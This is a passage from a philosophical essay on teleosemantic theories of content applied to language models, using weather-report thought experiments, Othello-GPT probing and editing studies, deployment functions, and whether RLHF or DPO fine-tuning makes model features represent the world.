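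A better reply would be that rain may bring up a worm, but it does not explain why the toad's signal matches the worm's position. In the model's case, rain causes both the earlier words and the next one, so it does explain why the feature's activity matches the next word. Perhaps a condition that explains this match should count as the content.

However, light from the fly and the image on the frog's retina also explain why the frog's signal matches the fly. If whatever explains the match is a candidate for the content, the image is a candidate again. Millikan avoided this by taking the signal as given and looking at what the consumer then needed. If we do the same for the rain feature, the output layer needs only the right next token. A consumer-based theorist therefore cannot easily accept the improved reply and keep the reasoning that excluded the retinal image.

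In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2023) argues more generally that teleosemantics loses its explanatory force when we apply it to a language model. His reason is that training selects the model for what he calls "linguistic adequacy", whereas a frog goes hungry when its detector misfires. This seems right for Millikan's theory applied to the output layer, but too strong as a claim about all teleosemantic theories. Neander's theory still assigns rain as the feature's content in the simplest cases, because it does not require rain to matter to the consumer.

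In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière think that prediction can select for states that track whatever generates the data, but they find this most plausible in formally constrained domains such as board games. Weather reports are much less constrained, since their writers can lie, guess or change the subject.

### Later layers

Layers between the feature and the output layer may also use the feature, combining its activity with other information before the output layer makes a prediction. Landau and Keren emphasise that a state's content depends partly on what the system is set up to do with it. Researchers therefore have to identify which passages activate the rain feature and trace what happens to it after it becomes active.

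Suppose the network in the invented town has separate features for rain and for the stand-in, and a later layer combines them to predict the report. That layer needs the rain feature to be active on rainy days and inactive on dry ones, at least when the regular reporter is working. On the stand-in's days, it predicts "dry" whatever the weather. The rain feature can therefore be correct about a rainy day even when the newspaper is about to print "dry", which would be impossible if the feature's content concerned only the next word.

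An opponent could say that the feature represents what the regular reporter would write, rather than the weather. In this town the two always agree, so the later layer's success is not evidence for one description over the other.

The two descriptions would no longer match if the regular reporter never noticed drizzle and always called it "dry". The later layer would then predict better with a feature that ignored drizzle, so its success would depend on the reporter's habits rather than the rain. Another part of the network might still need information about drizzle to predict a different article. Later layers can therefore give a feature content about the weather only if some part of the network predicts better when the feature matches the weather itself.

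### When a model uses a correspondence with the world

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, examines when this sort of condition holds for representations that work somewhat like maps. A structural correspondence exists when relations among inner states match relations among things in the world. For example, if a model's activity along some direction is weak for drizzle, stronger for a shower and strongest for a downpour, the order of the activations matches the order of the amounts of rain.

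Williams describes one such correspondence, found by Abdou and colleagues, who compared language models' activations for colour words with a standard three-dimensional colour chart. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant.

Such correspondences are too easy to find to give a state its content. Williams observes that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain would still not represent the asteroids, because they have nothing to do with the frog's success. Following Shea, Williams requires the system to exploit the correspondence. Its processing must be sensitive to the relations among its inner states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the things outside.

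Williams finds some evidence that language models meet the sensitivity requirement. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied how models answer questions about capital cities. In certain layers, the models added a vector to their activations, which changed the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector to the activations for "China", "Beijing" became more likely. The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so it does not reveal the whole mechanism, but it suggests that some relations between activations affect what these models produce.

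The requirement about success is harder to meet. A model might use a correspondence between its activations and how people use words. Because people's words often reflect the world, its activations would then correspond to the world too, but only as a side effect. The same problem arises in the rain example, since people write about floods more often after a downpour than after drizzle. An ordering of weather words could therefore improve predictions whether or not the amount of rain mattered separately.

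Williams illustrates the two kinds of success with an example. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but most people haven't heard the news and still write "Warsaw". A model with no further training also answers "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write.

Williams decides which task the model has by looking at what stabilised its behaviour during training, as Shea does for animals. Because pre-training rewarded only the right next token, a purely pre-trained model's task is to predict text. This seems to rule out contents about the world, since a model that takes in and produces only text does not act on capitals or rain.

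Williams answers that a model could perform a task about text by using facts about the world at an intermediate step. For example, a model continuing a passage in the style of someone bad at geography might start with the actual capitals and then alter its answer to match that person's mistakes. Accuracy about the capitals would help explain its success, even though a good prediction would sometimes name the wrong one. The invented network with separate features for rain and the stand-in would work similarly.

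Another model could make the same predictions by relying only on patterns among words, so Williams proposes an experiment. Researchers would change the activations so that they corresponded more closely to the real relations between countries and capitals, and separately to the statistics of the words, then compare how much each change improved the predictions. For a pre-trained model, an improvement means a higher probability for the words people are likely to write, not for the true answer. The experiment needs cases where the two correspondences differ. Williams suggests that "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with its capital, Canberra.

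This test could rule out a model that relies only on how often words appear together. It is less able to rule out a model that has learned what people write when they state a country's capital. "The capital of Australia is" may usually be followed by "Canberra", even if Sydney is mentioned more often elsewhere. Changing the activations to match the real capitals would then improve the predictions, but so would changing them to match what people say the capitals are. These two changes differ only where many writers are wrong, and copying the error lowers the loss there, unless some intermediate step depends on the correct capital.

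Chen and colleagues have already tried part of such an experiment. Williams reports that they altered the activations of two pre-trained models in directions associated with latitude and longitude. Moving the activations away from a city's real coordinates made the models much worse at identifying the city's country. Williams has reservations because the researchers scored the models on true answers rather than probable ones and did not test a rival correspondence with word statistics.

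A small artificial example would make the comparison easier, because researchers could control both the weather and the newspaper's reports of it. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) similarly recommends using small language models as "laboratory organisms" for theories about which representations training selects.

### Deployment functions

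People rarely use a language model just to predict the next word. For example, a company could use one to read local reports and tell walkers which paths had rain yesterday. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) accepts that a model's training objective makes it a next-token predictor as well as a number cruncher, but argues that similar reasoning about functions should lead us to describe it as more than that.

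The 2026 conference abstract *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes that people's purposes determine the relevant functions. A system's deployment function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. The walkers' service therefore has the function of answering questions about rain, even if training rewarded only next-token prediction. A component's deployment function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's deployment function.

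According to the abstract, Hurshman objects that engineers cannot give functions to components they do not understand. The abstract answers with the example of Roman concrete. The Romans wanted concrete that would last in seawater, and theirs did because, unknown to them, some of its minerals formed tiny plates that resisted cracking. The abstract claims that forming these plates was a function of the minerals, because it contributed to the purpose for which the Romans made the concrete. In the same way, a rain feature could have the function of carrying information about rain even if nobody at the company knew the feature existed.

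This proposal changes what the consumer needs. If the service tells a walker that it rained yesterday, the answer is right only if it did rain, whatever the reports said:

Pr(right answer | answer "yes", rain, reports) = Pr(right answer | answer "yes", rain)

Rain now has the role that food has for the frog. The feature contributes to the service by tracking both tokens and rain, so contribution alone does not determine which of them it represents. But we can choose rain by applying Millikan's reasoning to the whole service. On that reading, when a mistaken report activates the feature on a dry day, it misrepresents the weather.

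It is doubtful that this content is the system's own, since a true answer counts as a success only because people want one. The feature can have a deployment function without anyone interpreting it, and whether it helps the service give true answers depends on the network and the weather. But if the company closed the service and sold the same network to novelists as a writing aid, the feature would lose the function of carrying information about real rain, even though every weight would be the same. By contrast, a frog's signal would still be about food if every biologist lost interest in frogs.

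The feature's content therefore depends partly on people's purposes, which determine what counts as success, as well as on how the network uses the feature to achieve it. This dependence is acceptable if we want to explain what AI systems represent, given that human intentions already have meaning. But the account does not show that a model's states could have meaning independently of people's purposes, as teleosemantic theorists think a toad's states can.

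Deployment functions can also vary between users. If a walker and a novelist used the same network at the same time, the same activity might represent rain in one conversation but not in the other. The abstract's definition seems to allow this. Training-based functions do not vary between users, because they belong to the network itself.

The abstract's main argument for deployment functions is that they suit researchers who study the insides of networks. These researchers want to predict and correct failures in the tasks that people use models for now, an interest the abstract describes as largely ahistorical. But a network's history can help explain its failures. If the walkers' service repeats a popular mistake about the weather, it may do so because pre-training rewarded the model for repeating what people wrote. A researcher could use deployment functions to classify the answer as a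 failure and training history to explain it.

### What the reader reads

A walker who reads "It rained yesterday" uses the sentence to form a belief about the weather. The walker never reads the rain feature, so the walker's success bears directly on what the sentence means and only indirectly on what the feature represents.

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod 2024) applies Millikan's theory to the words that models produce. Millikan holds that words and sentence types survive because speakers and hearers both benefit from using them in a certain way. Declarative sentences, for example, have the function of producing true beliefs in hearers. A word's meaning on a given occasion depends on this history of use, and the speaker needs no particular thought or intention to give it that meaning.

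Grindrod argues that the function of words helps to explain a language model's output, because pre-training made the model sensitive to the factors that lead people to use words. He contrasts this with a program that chooses each word by looking only at the word before it, which would probably not capture those factors. Copying the shape of a word is not enough. An ant might happen to trace a sentence in the sand, but the function of the words would not explain why it made those marks. On Grindrod's view, if a language model produces the sentence "It rained yesterday", the sentence means that it rained yesterday and is false if it did not.

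None of this determines what the model's features represent. A sentence could get its meaning from centuries of human use even if every feature that helped produce it represented only patterns among words. Treating the whole model as a representation doesn't determine what its features represent either. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that a large language model represents a class of appropriate texts which its makers have constructed, and that people mostly use it to generate fictitious examples of that class.

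Grindrod denies that pre-training gives a model the kind of function its inner states would need to represent the world. He imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. The model would probably still learn to predict the next token and produce new text that fits the language's patterns.

The example shows that a model can predict text well without tracking anything in the world. A model trained on weather reports may still track something in the world, because rain helped to produce those reports. On Neander's theory, that difference could give the two models' features different contents. But the output layer succeeds in both models by giving a high probability to the token that comes next.

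## Board positions inferred from lists of moves: many texts with one cause

Board games are a better test case for theories of content than weather, because nobody can say exactly what weather led to each sentence of a model's training text. A list of moves determines which pieces stand where, so researchers can compare a network's activations with a position that the list never describes. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess for this purpose, but the best-known experiments since have used the simpler game of Othello.

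Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares that starts with four discs in the centre. Every new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so the position depends on more than which squares are occupied.

### Networks that receive only moves

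In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to continue lists of Othello moves. These networks, known as Othello-GPT, had one token for each of the 60 squares outside the centre. They received neither the rules nor information about which squares are neighbours. One network learned from about 140,000 championship games, and another from 20 million games in which a program picked legal moves at random.

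On new games, the random-game network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship network and 93.29 per cent for an untrained one. To test whether memorisation could explain the low error rate, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, and trained a network on the rest. It made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time on lists it had not been trained on.

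Predicting legal moves is weak evidence that a network tracks the board position. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that always gives each column the same probability picks a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, although it carries no information about the board.

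### Reading the board from activations

Li and colleagues therefore trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's activations as input and predict whether each square is black, white or empty. A linear probe, which uses only weighted sums of the activations, did badly. A nonlinear probe got only 1.7 per cent of squares wrong in the random-game network, compared with about 26 per cent in an untrained network.

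Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probe had failed. The network encodes whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. A linear probe with the categories "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified about 99.6 per cent of squares correctly.

These percentages need a baseline, because part of the board is easy to predict from the moves. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers that had no access to the network. Their inputs included which squares had been used, by which player and how long ago, but left out all captures. They classified 80 per cent of squares correctly.

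| What the classifier uses | Categories | Squares correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network, nonlinear probe | Black, white, empty | About 74% | Li and colleagues |
| Championship network, nonlinear probe | Black, white, empty | 90.6% | Li and colleagues |
| Random-game network, nonlinear probe | Black, white, empty | 98.3% | Li and colleagues |
| Random-game network, linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% | Nanda and colleagues |
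| No network, only where and when players placed discs | Either set | 80–81% | Garg |

When Garg repeated the linear test using the categories black and white, the probe scored 74 per cent. This is below the baseline, so it is no evidence that the network computes captures. With "mine" and "yours", his linear probe scored almost 99 per cent, closing 92 per cent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The case that the network encodes the board is therefore strong, but it depends on using these relative categories.

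Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a probe could also recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules during its own training, and calculate a position that the network never represents. A linear probe is probably too simple to do this. Better evidence that the network represents the position comes from altering the activations and seeing what the network then predicts.

### Changing one disc

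Li and colleagues gave the network part of a game and adjusted its activations until the probe's output for one square changed. They then compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves in the altered position, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, they created positions that no legal game could reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

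Nanda and colleagues achieved similar results by adding one vector to the activations at each layer. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

Adjusting a single layer has some effect, but Li and colleagues got their best results by adjusting five. In one illustrated case, they changed a disc at one layer and the next layer restored it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that several layers build up the encoded board while also using it to make predictions. The producer and the consumer overlap, as they do in Millikan's bacterium.

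Later studies have extended the result. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports successful probes and edits in a network trained on human chess games, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) applies new probing methods to several other language models. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), OthelloGPT first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves.

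That is probably not the whole procedure. Nanda and colleagues found that, from the middle of the game onwards, the network often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. It may be able to use shortcuts when few empty squares are left. Edits to its internal board still changed its late-game predictions correctly, so it still uses that board alongside any shortcuts.

### Is the position a cause?

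It is tempting to treat the position as a hidden cause of the text, like the rain behind a weather report. But rain causes both the earlier words of a report and the next one. The position after twenty moves did not cause the first twenty tokens. The moves produced the position, and they also led to the tokens that record them. The position then limits the twenty-first move:

tokens so far ← moves so far → position → next move → next token

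Neander's theory requires a state's content to be among its causes, so the network's code for the current position cannot, strictly speaking, be about that position.

Neander's theory can come close, however. The moves caused the tokens, and they have the property of leaving a certain player's disc on a certain square. The code for that square would mostly have been the same if different moves had left the same disc there, but it would have been different if that player had lost the square. By her causal test, the network therefore responds to the play because of how it left the square. Her rule then makes the content about the play rather than the tokens, since the tokens carry information about the play and responding to them was useful as a means of responding to it. The content is roughly "play so far has left a disc of the player to move on A4", which is true exactly when there is such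 a disc on A4.

Under a strict statistical definition of information, a list of moves carries information about the position because it fixes the position with a probability of one. A position that several lists can produce does not fix the list, so this definition restores the asymmetry that a looser statistical definition lacked. But the list also fixes the number of moves played, and that number doesn't fix the list, so the definition can't select the position on its own.

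What training rewarded does more to select it. In the random games,

Pr(next move | position, earlier moves) = Pr(next move | position)

where the position includes whose turn it is. In a weather report, the writer's beliefs and plans come between the rain and the next word. In a random game, nothing but chance comes between the position and the next move.

The set of legal moves passes this test too, because the program chose from that set without using anything else about the position. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, provide evidence that networks favour this set over the position itself. They fine-tuned networks on small datasets that gave each position a random label, then checked how the networks labelled other lists of moves. The Othello networks generalised more by the legal next moves than by the position.

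This counts against the idea that the position organises everything the network learns, but it is compatible with the codes for single discs that the edits revealed. A network could work out the discs in order to find the legal moves, and fine-tuning could then build mainly on the legal moves. The codes for discs would then still have the function of tracking discs, as an intermediate step.

The random games raise a further doubt, because no one placed any discs. If "disc" means a piece of plastic, the random-game network cannot have the function of tracking discs. But a program must work out captures to choose legal moves, so it presumably kept a record of the position in memory, and that record helped to cause the next move. The best candidate for what the network has the function of tracking is therefore a position in a game, which can be realised by discs on a table or by numbers in a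 computer's memory.

The championship network's move lists came from games played on real boards. If a scorekeeper writes C6 when the player moved to C5, the encoded board may fit the list perfectly but be wrong about the game. There is much less room for such a mismatch with the random games, since only a fault between the program's memory and its output file could produce one.

### Two orders, one position

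Schulte's theory starts with constancy, so different lists should produce the same inner state when they lead to the same position. For example, the moves C5, C6, D6 and the moves D6, C6, C5 both leave white discs on C6 and E4 and black discs on C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5. The lists begin and end with different tokens, just as the toad's prey produces different images at different distances.

Vafa and colleagues (2024) test, among other things, whether a network allows the same continuations after two lists of moves that lead to the same position. According to the summary in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), the random-game network treats the two lists as one position, but the championship network predicts a move after one list that it rejects after the other. The championship network therefore lacks this constancy even though it has real boards in its history, which the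 random-game network does not.

Even in the random-game network, the code for a black disc that nobody captures alternates between "mine" and "yours" as the turn passes, so neither code goes with a constant colour. On Schulte's theory, the "mine" code could represent that the disc belongs to the player to move, but not that it is black.

His argument also requires the lists to have varied while training was giving the code its function. After the opening, a given complete position probably occurred only once in the 20 million games, so the lists leading to it varied little. But a disc of the player to move must have been on A4 after very many different lists, so the argument can apply to the codes for single squares.

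### What the lists have in common

In the case of colour, Balthazar objected that a simple property of the light may accompany every success. The code for an empty square raises the same difficulty, because every list that leaves A4 empty lacks the token A4. Nanda and colleagues found that the network identifies empty squares by detecting in its first layer which tokens have occurred. After that step, a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy.

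The absence of a token is a single property rather than a long list of alternatives, and it is closer to the network in the causal chain than any game is. An empty square is also an absence, so any doubt about whether absences are natural properties applies to empty squares too.

A disc's owner, by contrast, depends on the captures. The lists' common feature is that playing them out leaves a disc of the player to move on A4. Li and colleagues observe that a program to calculate this is easy to write. Such a program could work on tokens without mentioning a board, but it would have to track every capture, which amounts to reconstructing the board. Garg's results support this, since simple summaries of the moves reach only about 80 per cent.

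| Candidate | Code for "A4 is empty" | Code for "A4 holds a disc of the player to move" |
|---|---|---|
| One particular list of moves | Excluded, because the lists varied | Excluded, because the lists varied |
| What all the lists have in common | A simple property and the nearest, so Schulte's theory selects it | An elaborate condition, arguably a list in disguise |
| How play left the square | Just as natural but further away | Selected, if the condition above is less natural |

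On this reading, the network represents tokens when it encodes an empty square but the game when it encodes an occupied one. This is hard to accept because later layers combine both codes to find legal moves. Neander's rule traces both codes back to the play. A theory based on how later layers use the codes would also treat them alike, since finding legal moves requires both to match the position.

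### One bridge in many languages

Two lists of Othello moves may differ only in order, whereas English and Japanese descriptions of the same subject may share no tokens. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2024) describes a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that also accepts images. The feature became active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and at photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had used only text to find it. When they kept the feature's activity artificially high, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

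This case resembles Dretske's rattlesnake detector more than size constancy, because the routes are of different kinds. English words, Japanese words and photographs share no simple property at the model's input. They belong together because they are all of or about the bridge, so it is implausible that the feature represents any one of them or a list of them all.

Something other than the bridge could unite them. A feature for Sherlock Holmes could respond to his name in many languages and to illustrations of a man with a pipe, although Holmes never existed. Those texts and pictures all come from Conan Doyle's stories and what people made of them. Agreement across languages and images can therefore show that a feature isn't about particular words, but it doesn't show that the feature reaches past a shared topic of conversation to an object in the world.

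The evidence is also limited because researchers usually label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, and a name may be spelled similarly in several languages. A feature that seems multilingual may therefore be responding to spelling. Garg found that the letters in place names predict 61 per cent of the variation in the places' locations around the world, while probes on the language model Llama-2-70B reach 91 per cent. For places within New York City, the figures are 33 and 36 per cent, too close to show that the model has a map of the city. A similar spelling baseline would make claims about multilingual features more convincing, especially for languages with different scripts.

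A model that takes in images also needs a suitable history. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that it may represent only patterns among pixels, unless its training selected states for carrying information about something else.

### Do tokens count as perception?

Neander and Schulte restrict their theories to sensory-perceptual states, and Othello-GPT's encoding of the board may not be one. When people follow a game in a newspaper, they see letters and numbers and then work out the position. Only the first step is perception. Someone could say that Othello-GPT likewise takes in tokens and infers a board, so theories of perception apply at most to its earliest layers.

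However, Neander's reason for excluding concepts does not apply here. A person can have the concept of a toad without being able to tell toads from frogs. Othello-GPT can represent an occupied square only through the code it produces automatically from the tokens, and researchers can ask what that code has the function of responding to.

The support for some of the details does not carry over. Neander and Schulte could cite vision science for the view that vision represents surface properties, and Schulte's preference for the nearer cause depends on that view. Nothing in a list of moves is related to the position in the way an insect's colour is related to the potassium inside it. The immediacy condition, which implies that the code for an empty square is about tokens, therefore has little justification in the case of text. Extending Schulte's theory to language models would require a new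 reason for stopping at one link of the causal chain rather than another.

### Positions that training never included

If a code could represent only what occurred during training, most of Othello-GPT's encodings of boards would have no content. The philosopher Fabian Hundertmark has raised the same problem for Neander's account of perception. Suppose that a cell's firing rate depends on the wavelength of light according to a smooth formula, and that light of exactly 479 nanometres never reached the eyes of the animal's ancestors. The ancestors' successes fit the Hypothesis that the cell's function is to follow the formula at every wavelength no better than the hypothesis that its function is to do something else at 479 nanometres and follow the formula everywhere else.

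Hundertmark answers that functions depend on dispositions. The ancestors' cells were disposed to follow the formula, and this disposition, which also covers 479 nanometres, made a difference to their success. He prefers this to Neander's answer, which appeals to similarities between the inner states and the properties they represent, and to a rule that favours the simplest function. By the same reasoning, whether a heart rate is a malfunction does not depend on whether any heart has beaten at that rate before.

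This works well for the random-game network. Training strengthened a disposition to infer the state of the squares from the moves, and the network trained without C5 openings still predicted legal moves for lists that were not in its training data. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, success on a new list is not always evidence of success on a new position. The list C5, C6, D6 was missing from that network's training, but D6, C6, C5 leads to the same board and may have been included.

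Positions that no legal game can reach are new, but no list of legal moves could make the network encode them. The network has no disposition to respond to them, so Hundertmark's answer does not apply directly. But the code for each square is familiar, and only the combination is new. The content of the whole can come from the contents of the parts, much as a new sentence gets its meaning from familiar words.

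A disposition can also fail at times without losing its function. Cao and colleagues found that the random-game network becomes more likely to make an illegal move as a game goes on, with the probability reaching 7.1 per cent at the 58th move. If an incorrectly encoded disc causes an illegal prediction, the network has misrepresented the square, because training strengthened correct tracking.

The championship network is harder to judge. When researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. It may have a general disposition to track captures that often fails after strange moves, in which case its codes misrepresent the board after such a move. Or it may have a narrower disposition that covers only the sort of play found in championships, in which case its codes may have no function after a strange move.

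Examining the mechanism could help decide between these descriptions. Cao and colleagues describe work by Singh and colleagues in which single neurons of Othello-GPT each respond to any of several board patterns. If the championship network has one part that tracks captures correctly even after strange moves and a later part that fails to use the result, its board codes keep their function. If it relies instead on separate responses to patterns that experts often produce, training gave each response a function only for positions of that kind.

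## A chat model rewarded for true answers

Pre-training adjusts a model to predict what people write, whether or not it is true. When developers then fine-tune it into a chat model, they can reward true answers and discourage false ones. If such rewards select features for carrying information about the weather, the rain feature could come to represent rain even if pre-training gave it only the function of predicting words.

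### From ratings to weights

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes it, people first rank a model's answers by criteria such as harmfulness, and developers combine the rankings if several people judged the same answer. The developers use the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would rate other answers. They then adjust the language model so that it is more likely to produce answers the reward model scores highly.

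A newer method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), does without the reward model. Suppose a judge prefers answer A to answer B. The following quantity measures how far fine-tuning has shifted the model towards A:

m = ln(new Pr(A) / old Pr(A)) − ln(new Pr(B) / old Pr(B))

Here "old" refers to the model before this stage of training. The loss is

L = ln(1 + e^(−βm))

where β is a positive number that the developers choose. At the start, m is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If β is 1, doubling the probability of A and halving that of B lowers the loss to about 0.22. The judge's preference determines which answer counts as A, so the truth of the answers affects the weights only if it affected the judge.

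### The vector grounding argument

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (final version 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model's states can be about the world independently of what people read into them. The vectors are the lists of numbers a model computes with. The argument takes two conditions from teleosemantic theories. A state must carry information about something through a suitable causal connection, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

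Coelho Mollo and Millière think the first condition is easy to meet. Like Goldstein and Levinstein, they accept an indirect causal link through the people who wrote the training text. A model has no direct contact with the things those people wrote about, but people often lack it too. In a 2025 version of the article, they give the example of enriched uranium. Hardly anyone has been near any, but people who have only read about it can think about it. A model trained on their writing extends the same chain of testimony.

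The second condition is harder to meet, because pre-training rewards the model only for predicting the right next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction the model's proximate function. Its ultimate functions are whatever it achieves by predicting tokens, and these can involve the world, as when the model's task is to describe something accurately.

Their clearest example is a model that developers fine-tune with DPO on the rankings of judges who care only about factual accuracy. The training makes accurate answers more probable. Some of the model's inner states help produce those answers because they carry information about the subject. Training keeps the states for that reason, so carrying this information becomes their function. The model can still occasionally make things up, because a state can fail to perform its function. The argument covers only subjects on which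 the rankings emphasised accuracy.

Williams draws a similar contrast between the two stages. Pre-training makes a nonsensical answer improbable because people rarely write such things, whereas fine-tuning on human ratings can make it improbable because it is nonsense. *Are language models rational?* (2024) goes further and argues that fine-tuning can turn representations into beliefs. A pre-trained model might represent things without having any state whose standard of correctness is truth. If fine-tuning then selects states because they help produce truthful answers, truth becomes part of their standard of correctness.

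Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should make the difference between having meaning and lacking it, when pre-training explains most of what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer this complaint well by distinguishing the quality of a system's output from whether its states are about anything. Many simple animals have states that represent things, while a sophisticated machine might have none.

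The small size of the change causes another problem, because fine-tuning mostly starts with features that pre-training has already built, and a rain feature might come through it unaltered. A trait can acquire a new function if selection begins to preserve it for a new reason, as when feathers that kept an animal warm later helped its descendants to fly, but the new reason has to explain why the trait persisted. DPO discourages the new model from moving too far from the old one, so a feature may survive only because nothing in training changed it. To show that ratings gave the rain feature a new function, researchers would have to find that rewarding accurate answers strengthened it, or that it would have weakened without that reward.

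A model's finished weights are not enough to determine whether ratings gave its states meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that is only pre-trained but, by an extraordinary coincidence, ends up with the same weights as a fully fine-tuned one. They think it would lack whatever meaning the fine-tuned model's states got from the ratings.

### Prediction without ratings

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively, in both the article and a 2026 blog post, that next-token prediction alone is sometimes enough, mainly in domains with strict rules, such as board games. In the article, they reason that people can describe a single state of the world in a vast number of ways. A network with a limited number of weights cannot memorise all these descriptions, but it can predict many of them by tracking that state. However, many descriptions can also come from the same rumour or novel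 plot, so the limit on weights favours tracking the weather only in some cases.

They also suggest that a prompt could give a model a temporary function. In an experiment they cite, Patel and Pavlick gave language models a few examples that paired colour words with numerical codes, such as "cyan" with [0, 100, 100], and asked them for the codes of other colours. Which code is right depends on the colours themselves. However, the weights do not change during the task, and a wrong answer has no effect on the states that produced it. On Garson's theory or Shea's, a function requires earlier successes that helped keep something in place, and it is hard to find any in a single run of a model.

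### Facts or beliefs about them

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* agrees that fine-tuning changes what a model's features represent, but argues that it redirects them from co-occurrence statistics to human beliefs, as expressed in text and ratings. A fine-tuned rain feature would represent what people believe about the rain. The paper does not conclude that such a model is incompetent, because it argues that a system can understand something about the world without representations directed at the world.

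Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument does not directly exclude this alternative. In a footnote, they set aside worries about whether a state has one determinate content, on the grounds that theories of content should be scientific explanations rather than metaphysics. But whether the content concerns facts or beliefs affects which answers are mistakes, so a scientist who wants to explain why a model got something wrong needs to know which of the two it concerns.

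Decoding facts from a model's activations will not settle the dispute. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reran four published analyses of this kind with static word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers reflecting its associations with other words. The results can be used to compare what the activations contain with what word associations alone could supply. But word associations also carry information about the world. People write "umbrella" near "rain", for example, because they use umbrellas when it rains. Both sides can therefore expect researchers to find information about the world in the activations, and they disagree about which information training selected the features to carry.

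Cojocariu objects that a model's selection history in fine-tuning "borrows its world-connection from the raters rather than constituting its own". A rater compares an answer with her own beliefs and judges it, and the model receives only a number. She has dealt with rain, fire and cats, whereas the model has dealt only with text. In the frog's case, the animal that detects the fly is also the one that eats it or goes hungry.

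The source of the reward cannot be the whole problem, because people also train animals with rewards. A handler rewards a sniffer dog for sitting beside a suitcase that the handler believes contains explosives. The dog has no use for explosives, and a handler who has mixed up the suitcases will withhold the reward from a dog that was right. We would still say that the trained dog detects explosives, not the handler's beliefs about which suitcases contain them.

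Cojocariu can reply that the dog smells the explosives for itself. His objection then depends on contact with the world, which he calls causal coupling. If someone removes the fly, the frog's detector stops firing at once, whereas a model's states depend on text that people wrote about past encounters.

This contrast works better for some questions than for others. Suppose the company that advises walkers gives its model this morning's local reports and asks which paths had rain yesterday. If a path stayed dry, the writers of the reports usually don't mention rain there, and the rain feature stays inactive. The feature therefore varies with the weather, though with a delay and only through what the writers report. If someone asks the model what shape raindrops are, its answer comes from its training texts and would be the same tomorrow even if raindrops changed shape overnight. Most people's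 knowledge of enriched uranium similarly depends on what they have already read or heard.

He also imagines settlers on Mars with a language model from Earth. Their use of words soon changes, because "outside" now means a deadly vacuum. The model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air, and will do so until new text from Mars enters its training. Cojocariu takes this to show that the model tracks text about a world rather than the world itself. But a magnetic bacterium in the wrong hemisphere also keeps behaving in the way that suited its ancestors' surroundings, and teleosemantic theorists count this as the bacterium's error. The advice about fresh air could be an error of the same kind, so the case does not favour either side.

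*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) objects that people can freely alter the data, the ratings and the prompts, so nothing guarantees that a model represents the world. The same is true of a toad, since an experimenter can surround it with cardboard strips. A theory of content has to specify when a state is wrong, and it can do that even for a system that is easy to deceive.

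### A mistake that the raters share

Small raindrops are nearly round, and larger ones are flattened underneath. Many people think raindrops are shaped like teardrops, because artists draw them that way. Suppose all the raters believe this, and the model gives two answers when asked what shape raindrops are, "round or slightly flattened" and "like a teardrop". The raters prefer the false answer, and fine-tuning makes it more probable. Any feature that supported the true answer loses influence on this question.

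But a single question does not determine a feature's function. Suppose the developers use 100 questions. Popular belief is true on 80 of them and false on the other 20, where specialist books have the right answer. The pre-trained model has one feature that follows the specialists and another that follows popular belief. The table shows how many times the raters would reward each feature's answer, depending on how the raters work.

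| What the raters do | Specialist feature | Popular feature |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on memory and share all 20 popular mistakes | 80 | 100 |
| Look up 15 of the 20 and share the other 5 mistakes | 95 | 85 |
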